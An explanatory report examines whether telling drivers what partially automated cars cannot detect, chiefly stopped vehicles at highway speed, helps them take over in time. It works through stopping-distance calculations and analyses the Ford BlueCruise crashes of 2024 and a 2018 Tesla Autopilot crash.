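# Whether telling drivers what their car cannot detect helps them take back control in time

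## What the driver must do, and why stationary objects are missed

Many new cars have partial automation, which steers within the lane and holds a set speed and following distance while the driver watches the road. Among 2023 models from nine manufacturers that account for 80 percent of the US passenger fleet, 54 percent had lane centring and 68 percent had adaptive cruise control, which holds speed and distance. These figures appear in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on two collisions with stopped cars.

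Such systems do not respond to everything a person would brake for. Vehicles standing still in the lane are a long-known weak point, especially at high speed. Better sensors and software are one remedy, but a cheaper one is to tell drivers which objects their car misses, so that they expect the failure and step in. Here, "detection blind spot" means such a weakness, not the area hidden from the mirrors, and "disclosure" means telling drivers about it in a manual, a briefing, training or a message in the car. The question is whether disclosure gets drivers to brake or steer sooner, and whether that is soon enough.

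A car may be following a delivery van at 75 mph under partial automation when the van swerves around a broken-down car in the lane. The broken-down car, hidden until then, is now 100 metres ahead, three seconds away. The cruise control no longer has a van to follow and may hold its speed or even accelerate. Test engineers call this a cut-out, and carmakers know it well. According to Volvo Cars' *Switching target vehicles with Adaptive Cruise Control*, the car will brake for a stationary vehicle that comes into view this way at speeds below 30 km/h (20 mph). There is a warning for higher speeds.

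### Who has to notice the problem

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who does which part of the driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) defines the driving task to include steering, controlling speed, and detecting and responding to objects and events. A Level 2 system (partial automation) handles steering and speed but only a limited share of the detecting and responding. The driver does the rest and supervises the system throughout.

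A Level 3 system, or conditional automation, performs the whole driving task within its design limits, so the driver may stop watching the road. When it reaches a limit, it issues a takeover request (SAE's term is "request to intervene"), and the driver must resume steering or braking, which is called the takeover. An earlier edition of SAE International's standard, *J3016* (2016), specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request.

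Level 2 systems do not guarantee a takeover request. The car may sound various alarms, but it can request a takeover only if its software has registered a problem. If the software has classed a stopped car as roadside clutter, the system neither brakes nor warns the driver, which is known as a silent failure.

A late warning can leave the driver in much the same position. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding country road under partial automation. In tight bends the cars could drift over the centre line, and the message to take over the steering came only after they had crossed it. The researchers then reproduced this behaviour in a simulator with 32 drivers, all of whom ended up in the oncoming lane.

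Two other systems might still help in a silent failure, though neither is dependable. A driver monitoring system alerts the driver for looking away from the road, but it does not detect the stopped car. Automatic emergency braking is separate from the cruise control, and SAE does not count it as driving automation because it intervenes only for a moment. It commonly relies on the same kinds of sensor as the cruise control, so both may well miss the same obstacle.

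A driver who gets a takeover request does not need to know why the car has reached its limit, because the alarm is enough to start a response. In a silent failure there is no alarm, so the response depends on what the driver sees and believes. An attentive driver can respond without knowing anything about radar, since the stopped car is in plain view. But a driver who believes the car will brake has a reason to look away, or to wait even after seeing the stopped car. Telling drivers what the car cannot detect is meant to remove both reasons.

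### Why the sensors discount a stopped car

Radar detects stationary objects well enough, contrary to the usual explanation for why cars miss them. A radar unit emits radio waves and times the echo to get an object's distance. The shift in the echo's frequency, the Doppler effect, gives the speed at which the object approaches. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, point out that the processing software often discards standing objects after the radar has detected them, especially if the radar has never registered them moving. The software is therefore more likely to keep a car that stops in view of the radar than one that had already stopped when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed it.

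The reason for discarding them starts with the Doppler measurement. A car moving at speed v approaches a stationary object at v·cos θ, where θ is the object's angle from the direction of travel. Far ahead, cos θ is close to 1. At 75 mph, a broken-down car, a bridge and a sign gantry therefore all approach at very nearly 75 mph, so the measurement that separates a moving lorry from its surroundings cannot separate these three. *RaMOD* (Fang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes experimental software that uses this similarity. The software estimates the car's own motion, works out which Doppler readings fixed structures should produce, and suppresses echoes in that range before it looks for objects. This step makes sense for finding moving road users, which is the software's purpose, but it removes parked vehicles along with buildings.

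Height would distinguish a gantry, which a car can pass under, from a stationary car in its path. But automotive radar has a narrow vertical field of view and measures height poorly, as Scholtes and Eckstein explain. Distance makes the distinction harder because the gantry's angle above the horizontal shrinks. A gantry five metres above the radar is at 5.7 degrees from 50 metres away, but only 1.9 degrees from 150 metres, roughly where a fast car would have to start reacting.

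Mistaking a bridge for an obstacle is also dangerous, because the car may brake hard and be hit from behind. Scholtes and Eckstein cite recordings by comma.ai, a maker of driver-assistance equipment, in which overhead structures set off two of ten emergency-braking events where the driver did not intervene. A plastic container and a metal plate on the road set off two others. Suzuki warns in its Baleno manual that the radar may miss stopped vehicles and may mistake overpasses and road signs for vehicles.

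Carmakers therefore combine radar with a camera. According to the NTSB, they may still delay or withhold emergency braking for a stationary object if only the radar detects it, and a camera gets less visual information at night. Ford's representatives told the investigators that the long range used at high speed makes the system more likely to pick a wrong target, and Ford set its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph.

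Designers choose how much evidence a system needs before it brakes, and a lower threshold can cause more false braking. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a radar-and-camera system tuned to miss as little as possible. It braked in all 33 staged emergencies, but also in all three sessions that contained no threat. Three sessions are very few, and the system did better in everyday driving, where it braked in 29 of 33 sessions, each time for a real obstacle. Still, its developers expect that a higher threshold would reduce false braking but also make the system miss some real obstacles.

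The choice is harder because stopped vehicles in the lane are rare. In a 1997 survey of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley traced many false alarms to designers who had set this kind of trade-off without considering how rarely the dangerous condition occurs. Suppose a car passes a thousand bridges and gantries for every stopped vehicle it meets in its lane. If the software mistakes one in a hundred of those structures for an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily ten times for every stopped vehicle it brakes for, and drivers switch such systems off.

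Cars can be built to miss fewer stationary objects. A US safety standard that most new cars must meet from September 2029 requires automatic emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not reduce the car's speed by any set amount. At 75 mph, the driver of a car that meets the standard may therefore still have to act to avoid a crash.

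### From a warning to a foot on the brake

The idea that drivers should know such limits is older than partial automation in cars. Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which leads people to stop monitoring it properly, and "disuse" to mean neglect of automation that would have helped. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See linked both to trust, which they defined as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and overtrust is trust that exceeds this. Because a system may perform well in one setting and badly in another, they advised teaching people how the situation affects the automation's capability, as well as its general reliability. Applied to driving, this advice means telling drivers that their car follows moving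 traffic well but may ignore a stopped car at 75 mph.

They cited some evidence for it. In one experiment, pilots who knew that a display predicting the paths of aircraft was not fully reliable adjusted their trust and divided their attention better between the prediction and the raw data. But the same review also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that trust guides reliance without determining it. Beliefs shape attitudes and attitudes shape intentions, but people act on their intentions only if circumstances, such as the available time, allow. People also keep relying on faulty automation when they know about the fault beforehand, which is dangerous unless they compensate for the fault themselves.

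For a disclosure to prevent a crash, seven steps must succeed. The driver has to receive it, understand it, and remember it, perhaps for years. The driver then has to keep watching the road through hundreds of hours in which the car handles everything. When the stopped vehicle appears, the driver must recognise the situation, expect no help from the car, and act. If each step succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all seven would succeed 48 percent of the time. The real steps are not independent, and no single study has measured them all, but the calculation shows why success at one step is little evidence that the disclosure will prevent a crash.

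The best argument that the chain can work is that drivers brake sooner when they expect to have to. Paula and colleagues cite a German review of 160 sources on reaction times, which found that drivers brake after about 0.7 seconds when they strongly expect to have to, and after 1.0 to 1.5 seconds when the event surprises them. They also cite a study in which drivers who knew the limits of a partially automated system, and had experience with it, braked about as quickly as in manual driving. Because these drivers had both, either the knowledge or the experience may explain the result.

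Telling drivers what their car cannot detect changes what they believe about the car, but it does not make the hazard any less rare. A test driver who has been braking on cue all morning expects the next event within minutes. A driver who read a warning months ago may know about the car's limitation but still does not expect a stopped vehicle around the next bend, because there almost never is one. The NTSB cites laboratory work on this difference. When half of the road scenes in a video experiment contained a hazard, viewers could detect it from glimpses of less than half a second. When only one scene in a hundred did, viewers of brief clips missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 percent of trials.

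Drivers can also fail at the final step, acting. In a second simulator test by Paula and colleagues, the car braked for no reason and the drivers had to override it by pressing the accelerator. Of the 32 drivers, 16 had received information like that in real manuals. In total, 25 drivers failed to override the braking, including at least nine of those who had been informed. Braking for a stopped car is less unusual than pressing the accelerator while the car brakes, so drivers may hesitate less, but some still hesitate. In Volvo's test-track experiments, some informed drivers looked at the hazard and still crashed.

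### What "in time" means

A car travelling at speed v covers a distance v·t while the driver reacts for t seconds. It then needs v²/2a to stop if it brakes at a constant deceleration a. The stopping distance is the sum:

d = v·t + v²/2a

A car travelling at 33.4 metres per second (about 75 mph) covers 67 metres during a reaction time of 2 seconds. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, the car needs another 70 metres to stop, for a total of 137 metres.

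In the cut-out behind the delivery van, the driver had 100 metres. Braking takes 70 of them, which leaves 30 metres, or 0.9 seconds, to react. This is the time budget, which runs from when the driver could first notice the need to act until the last moment when acting still avoids the crash. A driver who reacts in 0.7 seconds stops just short of the stopped car, while one who needs 1.0 to 1.5 seconds hits it at between 15 and 40 mph. So even the few tenths of a second that expectation can save are worth having, if the disclosure really produces that expectation.

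Partial automation can use up more time than that. Paula and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Level 2 system failed to react to a braking vehicle ahead, and drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than in manual driving. With a surprised driver's reaction time added, the total is 2 to 3 seconds. A driver who brakes after 2 seconds crashes at 54 mph, and one who needs 3 seconds crashes before touching the brake.

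These impact speeds follow from a short derivation. Suppose that a driver who would just have stopped reacts later by Δt. The car covers an extra v·Δt at full speed, so the braking distance shrinks from v²/2a to v²/2a − v·Δt. Constant deceleration over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2as. What remains at the obstacle is

impact speed = √(2avΔt)

up to the point where no braking distance is left, at Δt = v/2a. For 75 mph and 8 m/s² the formula gives:

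| Delay beyond the last safe moment | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 16 mph (26 km/h) |
| 0.25 s | 26 mph (42 km/h) |
| 0.5 s | 37 mph (59 km/h) |
| 1.0 s | 52 mph (83 km/h) |
| 1.5 s | 63 mph (102 km/h) |
| 2.1 s or more | 75 mph (120 km/h), no braking |

Because impact speed rises with the square root of the delay in braking, the first tenths of a second of delay add the most speed. But a crash at 37 mph is much less dangerous than one at 75, so a driver who brakes half a second too late to avoid a crash may well still save a life. The NTSB cites an analysis of US crash data that put the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 percent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

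The formulas leave out steering, which can get a car around an obstacle that is too close for braking, if the next lane is free. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates car safety, uses cut-out tests in which the vehicle ahead comes into view two or three seconds before a collision, though that vehicle is moving and the test car travels at no more than 90 km/h. At 75 mph, even instant full braking would not quite avoid hitting a stationary vehicle two seconds away, so the driver could avoid it only by steering.

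### What the studies measure

Most research on takeovers concerns Level 3, where the car asks the driver to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and defined takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, typically turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. In one large analysis in their review, covering 520 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers, the mean was only 1.14 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a system that allows only the average takeover time gives many drivers too little time.

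The studies in the review recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds, measured from the request to the point where the system reaches its limit. A cut-out at 75 mph gives the driver far less time, and a silent failure comes with no request at all. The published takeover times could be too long or too short for Level 2 drivers, because Level 3 drivers get an alarm but may be absorbed in a video when it sounds, whereas Level 2 drivers are supposed to be watching the road already.

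Experiments on disclosure use several measures, some more informative about takeover than others. The crash rate is the most direct, but in a small experiment a few people can change it substantially, and it does not distinguish a crash at 16 mph from one at 75 mph. Reaction time can be used directly in the formulas above if it is measured from when the hazard becomes visible. It should be reported with the crash rate, because a group can react faster and still react too late. Other studies count how often participants correctly intervene when the car is about to fail and leave it alone when it is not. This tests whether participants recognize failures and identifies those who brake at everything, but unless the decision has a deadline, it does not show that they would have acted in time.

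Where drivers look is a less direct measure of takeover. More time looking at the road is a good sign, because drivers cannot recognise a hazard while looking away, but it does not prove that they responded. The NTSB describes a simulator study of manual driving in which hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds from collision, just as drivers looked up from a display in the car. After glances at the display of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

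Questionnaires are the least direct measure of whether a driver will brake in time. They record what drivers know about the system, their mental model of it, and how much they trust it. In Lee and See's terms, these are beliefs and attitudes, while reliance is behaviour. A higher knowledge score or lower trust rating after a briefing shows that the driver received the message and perhaps understood it, but it doesn't provide a reaction time to put into the formula.

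## Ford BlueCruise: a known limit the owner's manual left out

Within eight days in early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E SUVs drove into stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph and killed three people. Both were running BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation, in its hands-free mode. This mode lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped motorways, but they must keep watching the road, and a camera on the steering column checks where they look. The drivers did not brake or swerve, and the cars did not brake automatically.

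Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at such speeds, and the owner's manual did not mention this limit. The crashes therefore cannot show whether disclosure works. But the cars recorded where their drivers were looking in the last seconds before the crash, so we can work out what a disclosure would have had to change.

### San Antonio: a stopped car in plain view

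At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at just under 75 mph, about 5 mph over the limit. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane ahead. Nobody knows why it stopped, though its driver, who died in the crash, had about four times the legal limit of alcohol in his blood. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was light. According to the NTSB, the Ford driver had a clear view of the Honda for 1,300 feet (396 metres), or about 12 seconds at his speed.

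A woman in a Chevrolet had reached the Honda before the Ford driver did. She was controlling her speed herself, at what she estimated was 65 to 70 mph, and narrowly avoided the Honda with a quick lane change. In her mirror, she saw the Ford hit the Honda 5 to 15 seconds later. Because of this gap, the NTSB concluded that the Ford had not been directly behind her and that the crash was not a cut-out.

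A driver who sees a car ahead at night does not immediately see that it has stopped. The main cue is that it grows in the field of view. A car of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d, and if the driver approaches it at speed v, the angle grows at a rate of

Wv/d²

This growth is very slow at 396 metres and eight times as fast at 137 metres, the distance needed to stop at this speed, including a 2-second reaction. The driver therefore had less than 12 seconds of useful warning. Still, the NTSB judged that an attentive driver would have had enough time to recognise the hazard and begin to avoid it, as the Chevrolet driver did. The Honda's rear lights were probably on, although neither the Chevrolet driver nor the Ford driver remembered seeing them.

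The Ford driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. BlueCruise's driver monitoring system alerts drivers after they have looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. He got two alerts with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. The second alert means he had been looking away since at least 13 seconds before impact, so he was not watching the road when the Honda came into view.

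The car kept a detailed record of his gaze only for the last 5 seconds. In that time he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Even the shortest glance at the road reset the 5-second timer, and the software classified him as attentive throughout. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

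### Philadelphia: eyes forward, probably on a phone

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman drove her Mach-E into the Elantra at 72 mph, in roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car.

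The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. She was later charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication.

The driver had received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before the crash. The car's software recorded her as looking towards the windscreen for all of the last 5 seconds, and classified her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from 2 seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators sat another driver in the same position in a similar Mach-E and asked him to look at a phone held there. The software consistently classified him as looking at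 the windscreen.

In this case, a Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the same lane swerved around the stopped cars at the last moment, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford's sensor records begin 2 seconds before impact, when the Genesis was already in the next lane and the Elantra was 64 metres away. A car needs about 63 metres to stop from 71 mph under hard braking, even if the driver reacts instantly. Because the records start so late, the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had changed lanes or whether this was a cut-out. With no traffic in the way, the Elantra would have been visible for at least 524 feet, or 5 seconds.

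The same records show a silent failure. Between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact, the combined radar and camera data contained no vehicle ahead, although a camera image from 1 second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person beside it. At 0.4 seconds, the software registered a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond.

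### The 65 mph rule and the manual

Two systems with different limits might have braked for the stopped vehicles. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford told the NTSB that it chose this limit to avoid false alarms and sudden, needless braking. Below 65 mph, the cruise control may slow for a stationary vehicle, but only if the software identifies the object as a hazard with enough confidence.

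The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives a slightly lower threshold. Its *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), which opened the second stage of a defect investigation, reports that the cruise control ignores stationary objects at 62 mph and above. The difference would matter to a driver who set the cruise control to 64 mph to stay below the higher threshold.

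The rule covers only vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving, so the car can still slow down when the traffic ahead brakes to a halt. A driver who sees this many times may reasonably conclude that the car stops for all stopped vehicles, and may not learn otherwise until they approach one that was already standing still when the sensors first detected it.

Automatic emergency braking has no 65 mph cut-off, but it needs high confidence from the radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence when approaching a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. Drivers can switch emergency braking off while using BlueCruise, but neither driver had done so. The Mach-E had performed well in official and independent braking tests, but in those tests the car approached a stopped vehicle at no more than 50 mph.

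What drivers could learn from the manual was quite different:

| System | Limit with stationary vehicles | What the owner's manual said |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Does not slow for them above 65 mph | The system is not for crash warning or avoidance; no mention of the 65 mph rule |
| Automatic emergency braking | Ford does not expect it to respond at highway speed at night | Works for moving and stationary vehicles up to the car's top speed; may perform worse at night, especially if the vehicle ahead has no tail lights |

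A driver who read the whole manual would still not have known about the cruise control's limit. The driver might also have become more confident in the emergency braking, because the manual listed the car's top speed as the upper limit for detecting stationary vehicles. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting". Ford told drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, but did not tell them that above 65 mph they had to brake for a stopped car themselves.

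Some evidence suggests that owners misunderstood this limit. NHTSA collected 2,004 reports of non-crash problems with BlueCruise and Ford's related hands-on system, and found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had not responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Owners often wrote that they had not expected this and had to brake hard themselves, unless emergency braking activated. So some drivers who didn't know about the limit avoided a crash because they were watching the road. We can't tell from the complaints how common the misunderstanding is, since drivers who expected the car not to slow had less reason to complain.

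Ford knew before the launch that drivers misunderstood systems like BlueCruise, although the published findings concern steering. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes internal Ford studies from 2018 and 2019. In a test of Ford's own system on a California highway, 60 percent of drivers wrongly believed that the car would steer itself back if it left its lane. In a simulated event that required a takeover, 10 percent did not respond to the first warnings. Ford replied that it had improved the dashboard graphics and messages, and that nearly all test drivers understood the critical parts of the system after one drive. It is unclear whether those parts included how the system responds to stationary vehicles.

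### Would disclosure have helped?

To stop before hitting the Honda in San Antonio, the driver had to press the brake at least 2.1 seconds before impact, assuming hard braking at 8 m/s². His three glances at the road in the last 5 seconds began 3.6, 1.6 and 0.2 seconds before impact. Suppose that in one of these glances he had recognised that the Honda was standing still. His speed at impact would then have depended on how quickly he braked:

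| Start of the glance | Brakes after 0.7 s | Brakes after 1.5 s | Brakes after 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 s before impact | Stops in time | Barely stops in time | 36 mph |
| 1.6 s before impact | 56 mph | 73 mph | 75 mph |
| 0.2 s before impact | 75 mph | 75 mph | 75 mph |

The three reaction times represent a driver who strongly expects to brake, a surprised driver who reacts slowly, and one who has just taken a long look at a display. The car recorded the driver's gaze only five times a second, so the true glance times may differ slightly. If the glance had begun 0.2 seconds later, the driver who barely stops in time would instead hit the Honda at about 22 mph.

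Only the first glance came early enough to prevent the crash, and it lasted 0.4 seconds. The driver would probably not have recognised the hazard in such a short glance, even if he had known about the 65 mph rule. A driver who knows the rule also does not necessarily expect a stopped car at that moment, so disclosure would probably not have produced the 0.7-second reaction.

Knowing about this limit might have helped the driver more 8 seconds before impact, when the second alert sounded. The Honda was then 267 metres away, and he had nearly 6 seconds in which to start braking and still stop. The alert prompted him to look at the road, but a brief glance was enough to silence it. If he believed that the car would deal with anything in its lane, knowing that it would not slow for a stopped vehicle at this speed would have given him a reason to check the lane before returning to the map. This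 is the strongest case for disclosure in either crash, but there is no record of what he believed about stopped vehicles.

The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the San Antonio crash. The driver had bought the car new, driven it more than 11,000 miles, and shown knowledge of BlueCruise when he spoke to Ford after the crash. But this does not show that he knew about the 65 mph rule, which was not in the manual and which he could easily have missed despite his experience. The evidence suggests that general familiarity with partial automation is not enough to keep a driver attentive.

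Disclosure might also have made the drive seem riskier. The NTSB cites research in which drivers paid less attention to driving when they considered the situation less risky. An empty, straight motorway feels safe, but cars are most likely to exceed 65 mph there, and drivers least expect a stopped vehicle. A driver who knew about the rule would have a specific reason to distrust the system on such a road.

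In the Philadelphia crash, there is less reason to think disclosure would have helped in the last seconds. If the driver was looking at her phone, she could not have recognised the Elantra, whatever she knew about the cruise control. Alcohol probably made a timely response even less likely. To prevent this crash, disclosure would have had to influence an earlier decision, such as how fast to drive or whether to use BlueCruise.

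At 71 mph, with no other traffic in the way, the driver would have had about 3 seconds between the Elantra coming into view and the last moment to brake. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had 6.7 seconds. She would also have been below the cruise control's cut-off, and the car's warning and emergency braking systems would have been more likely to help. But a sentence in a manual probably would not have slowed her down. She had passed 45 mph signs at four points in the last mile, and she told police that she had been driving at no more than 64 mph.

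In San Antonio, the driver could have gone below 65 mph without breaking any rule, though other traffic might have been faster. This would have shortened his braking distance from 70 metres to about 51. The cruise control could then have responded to the Honda, but only if the software had classified it as a hazard with enough confidence. If Ford disclosed only the 65 mph cut-off, some drivers might wrongly assume that the car reliably stops for stationary vehicles below that speed.

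Drivers can also decide not to use a system because of what they know. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said at the hearing on the crashes that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centring because she knows she will get distracted (*Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, 2026). She is hardly a typical driver, and she based her choice on knowledge about herself, not about the sensors. But her example shows how information could prevent a crash without making anyone react faster.

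Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Carrier Management that people obviously buy systems like BlueCruise to help them drive home drunk. If he is right, knowing that the car may not respond to a stopped vehicle might make some of them reconsider. Others might still think driving drunk is safer with the system than without it. The NTSB could not interview the Philadelphia driver, so her reasons for using BlueCruise are unknown.

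### What the Board recommended, and how Ford replied

BlueCruise let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the posted limit, even with the feature that adjusts the speed to road signs. The NTSB wrote that expecting drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking at night and with stationary objects, while also judging the risks of speeding, was "not an effective safety strategy". This is a judgement about system design. The Board had not tested whether clear disclosure changes what drivers do, and these two crashes could not show whether it does.

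The Board had stronger evidence that drivers do not reliably follow general instructions. It cites a study of everyday driving in which drivers using partial automation that required their hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, despite a clear rule and constant reminders. The Board therefore preferred systems designed to keep drivers involved, for example by letting them share the steering with the automation. But telling drivers to hold the wheel is different from explaining when the car will fail to brake, so the study does not show whether an explanation would work better.

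According to Carrier Management, Michael Graham, the Board's vice chairman, was concerned that some systems have difficulty detecting stationary vehicles and that carmakers tell drivers this only in the owner's manual, which many people do not read from cover to cover. He added that the manual's warnings do not match the advertising. Homendy gave the example of a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretends to conduct a symphony with her eyes closed. For Ford's cruise control, even a driver who read the entire manual would not have found the 65 mph rule.

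Yet none of the recommendations asks carmakers to tell drivers more. In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB asked Ford to make two changes to its new vehicles:

- The driver monitoring system should add up repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts early enough to limit the time drivers spend looking away.
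- BlueCruise should work only with emergency braking switched on, and its speed control should allow less speeding, depending on the system's abilities, the traffic and the road.

The Board asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, along with better crash recording and reporting. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers and prevents or limits their driving. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds that match what the systems can do. Such guidelines could lead carmakers to reconsider designs like Ford's, but the Board did not ask Ford to remove the 65 mph rule.

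The monitoring changes address the San Antonio crash more directly than a new paragraph in the manual would. Euro NCAP, for example, requires a system to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least 2 seconds, and none of the driver's glances in the last 5 seconds before the crash would have reset it. Even with such a system, an alert might have come too late, and he would still have had to recognise the Honda and brake.

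Shepardson reported for Reuters on the day of the hearing that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. Homendy said the crashes would still have happened with Ford's updated version of BlueCruise. NHTSA, which then had three investigations into BlueCruise pending, said it would review the recommendations. One of those investigations, the engineering analysis opened in January 2025, is meant to evaluate how well drivers can respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. The Board asked in its letters for replies within 90 days, or by mid-July 2026.

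According to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, Ford had earlier told NHTSA that the system's safeguards had worked as designed and that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. Ford also maintains that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. But several studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers are more likely to do other things when partial automation is on. Another study in the NTSB's report found that Nissan and BMW vehicles with partial automation did not have lower crash rates than those without it.

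### What the rules require

The United States had no federal safety standard for partial automation when the NTSB completed its report in March 2026. The Department of Transportation had published four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but they covered only Levels 3 to 5. The Board found no comprehensive guidelines for Level 2 systems and did not identify any rule Ford had broken by leaving the 65 mph limit out of the manual. The braking standard that takes effect in 2029 will require better emergency braking but sets no such requirement for adaptive cruise control, so a carmaker could meet it and still sell a car whose cruise control does not slow for stationary vehicles at high speed.

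Homendy wants people to get safety information before they buy a car. Ideally, she said, the regulator would set minimum standards for safety technologies, test and rate them, and print the results on the car's window sticker, as it does for crash protection. Currently, a car can earn the top US safety rating of five stars without any collision-prevention technology.

European rules and ratings go further on driver monitoring and performance. The EU has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but they have covered adaptive cruise control since 2024, and in the current tests cars approach a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Such a test can reveal a limit like Ford's before the car reaches buyers. But a driver who sees only the overall score would still not know the speed above which the car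 will not brake for a stationary vehicle.

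## Tesla Autopilot: a limit printed in the manual

Tesla did publish the kind of limit that Ford left out. Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring function called Autosteer. Tesla warns in its owner's manuals that the cruise control may not brake for stationary vehicles, especially when the car is travelling over 50 mph and the vehicle ahead moves out of the way, revealing a stationary vehicle. This is about as specific as a disclosure in a manual can be, since it includes the object, the traffic situation and a speed.

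The warning about missed obstacles dates from 2018 or earlier, since it appears in the *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control* section of a 2018 Model 3 manual. Tesla adds there that the system may also react to vehicles that do not exist. In a Model S manual, Tesla extends the warning to slow-moving vehicles and objects only partly in the lane.

The warning is also one of many. Others tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, to watch the road at all times and never to depend on the cruise control to slow the car enough. To learn when the car fails, a driver has to pick those situations out of a long list of general instructions.

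### Culver City: a fire truck behind a lane change

On 22 January 2018, a 47-year-old man was driving his Model S to work on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Firefighters attending an earlier collision had left their truck diagonally across the carpool lane with its emergency lights flashing. At about 8:40 a.m., the Tesla hit the back of the truck at 31 mph with Autopilot on. The truck was empty, and the driver reported no injuries.

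Investigators used data from the car to work out the last 15 seconds, which they describe in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019):

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | The Tesla follows a vehicle in heavy traffic and speeds up from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 s | It follows a large SUV or pickup at 21 mph, and the gap shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
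| 4 to 3 s | The SUV or pickup moves into the lane to the right, revealing the fire truck |
| 3 to 0 s | With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla accelerates from 21 to 31 mph |
| 0.49 s | The system detects a stationary object and sounds a collision warning |

The car was accelerating towards a set speed of 80 mph, although the driver remembered setting 65. Neither he nor the automatic emergency braking applied the brakes, and he did not steer.

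This was a much easier cut-out than one at 75 mph. Based on the recorded speeds, the fire truck was about 35 to 44 metres away when it came into view. Even with the car accelerating, the driver had 2.2 to 3.2 seconds to press the brake pedal and still stop in time, if he could brake at 8 m/s². Most surprised drivers react faster than that if they are looking at the road. The collision warning came far too late, since a driver who braked the instant it sounded would still have hit the truck at about 18 mph.

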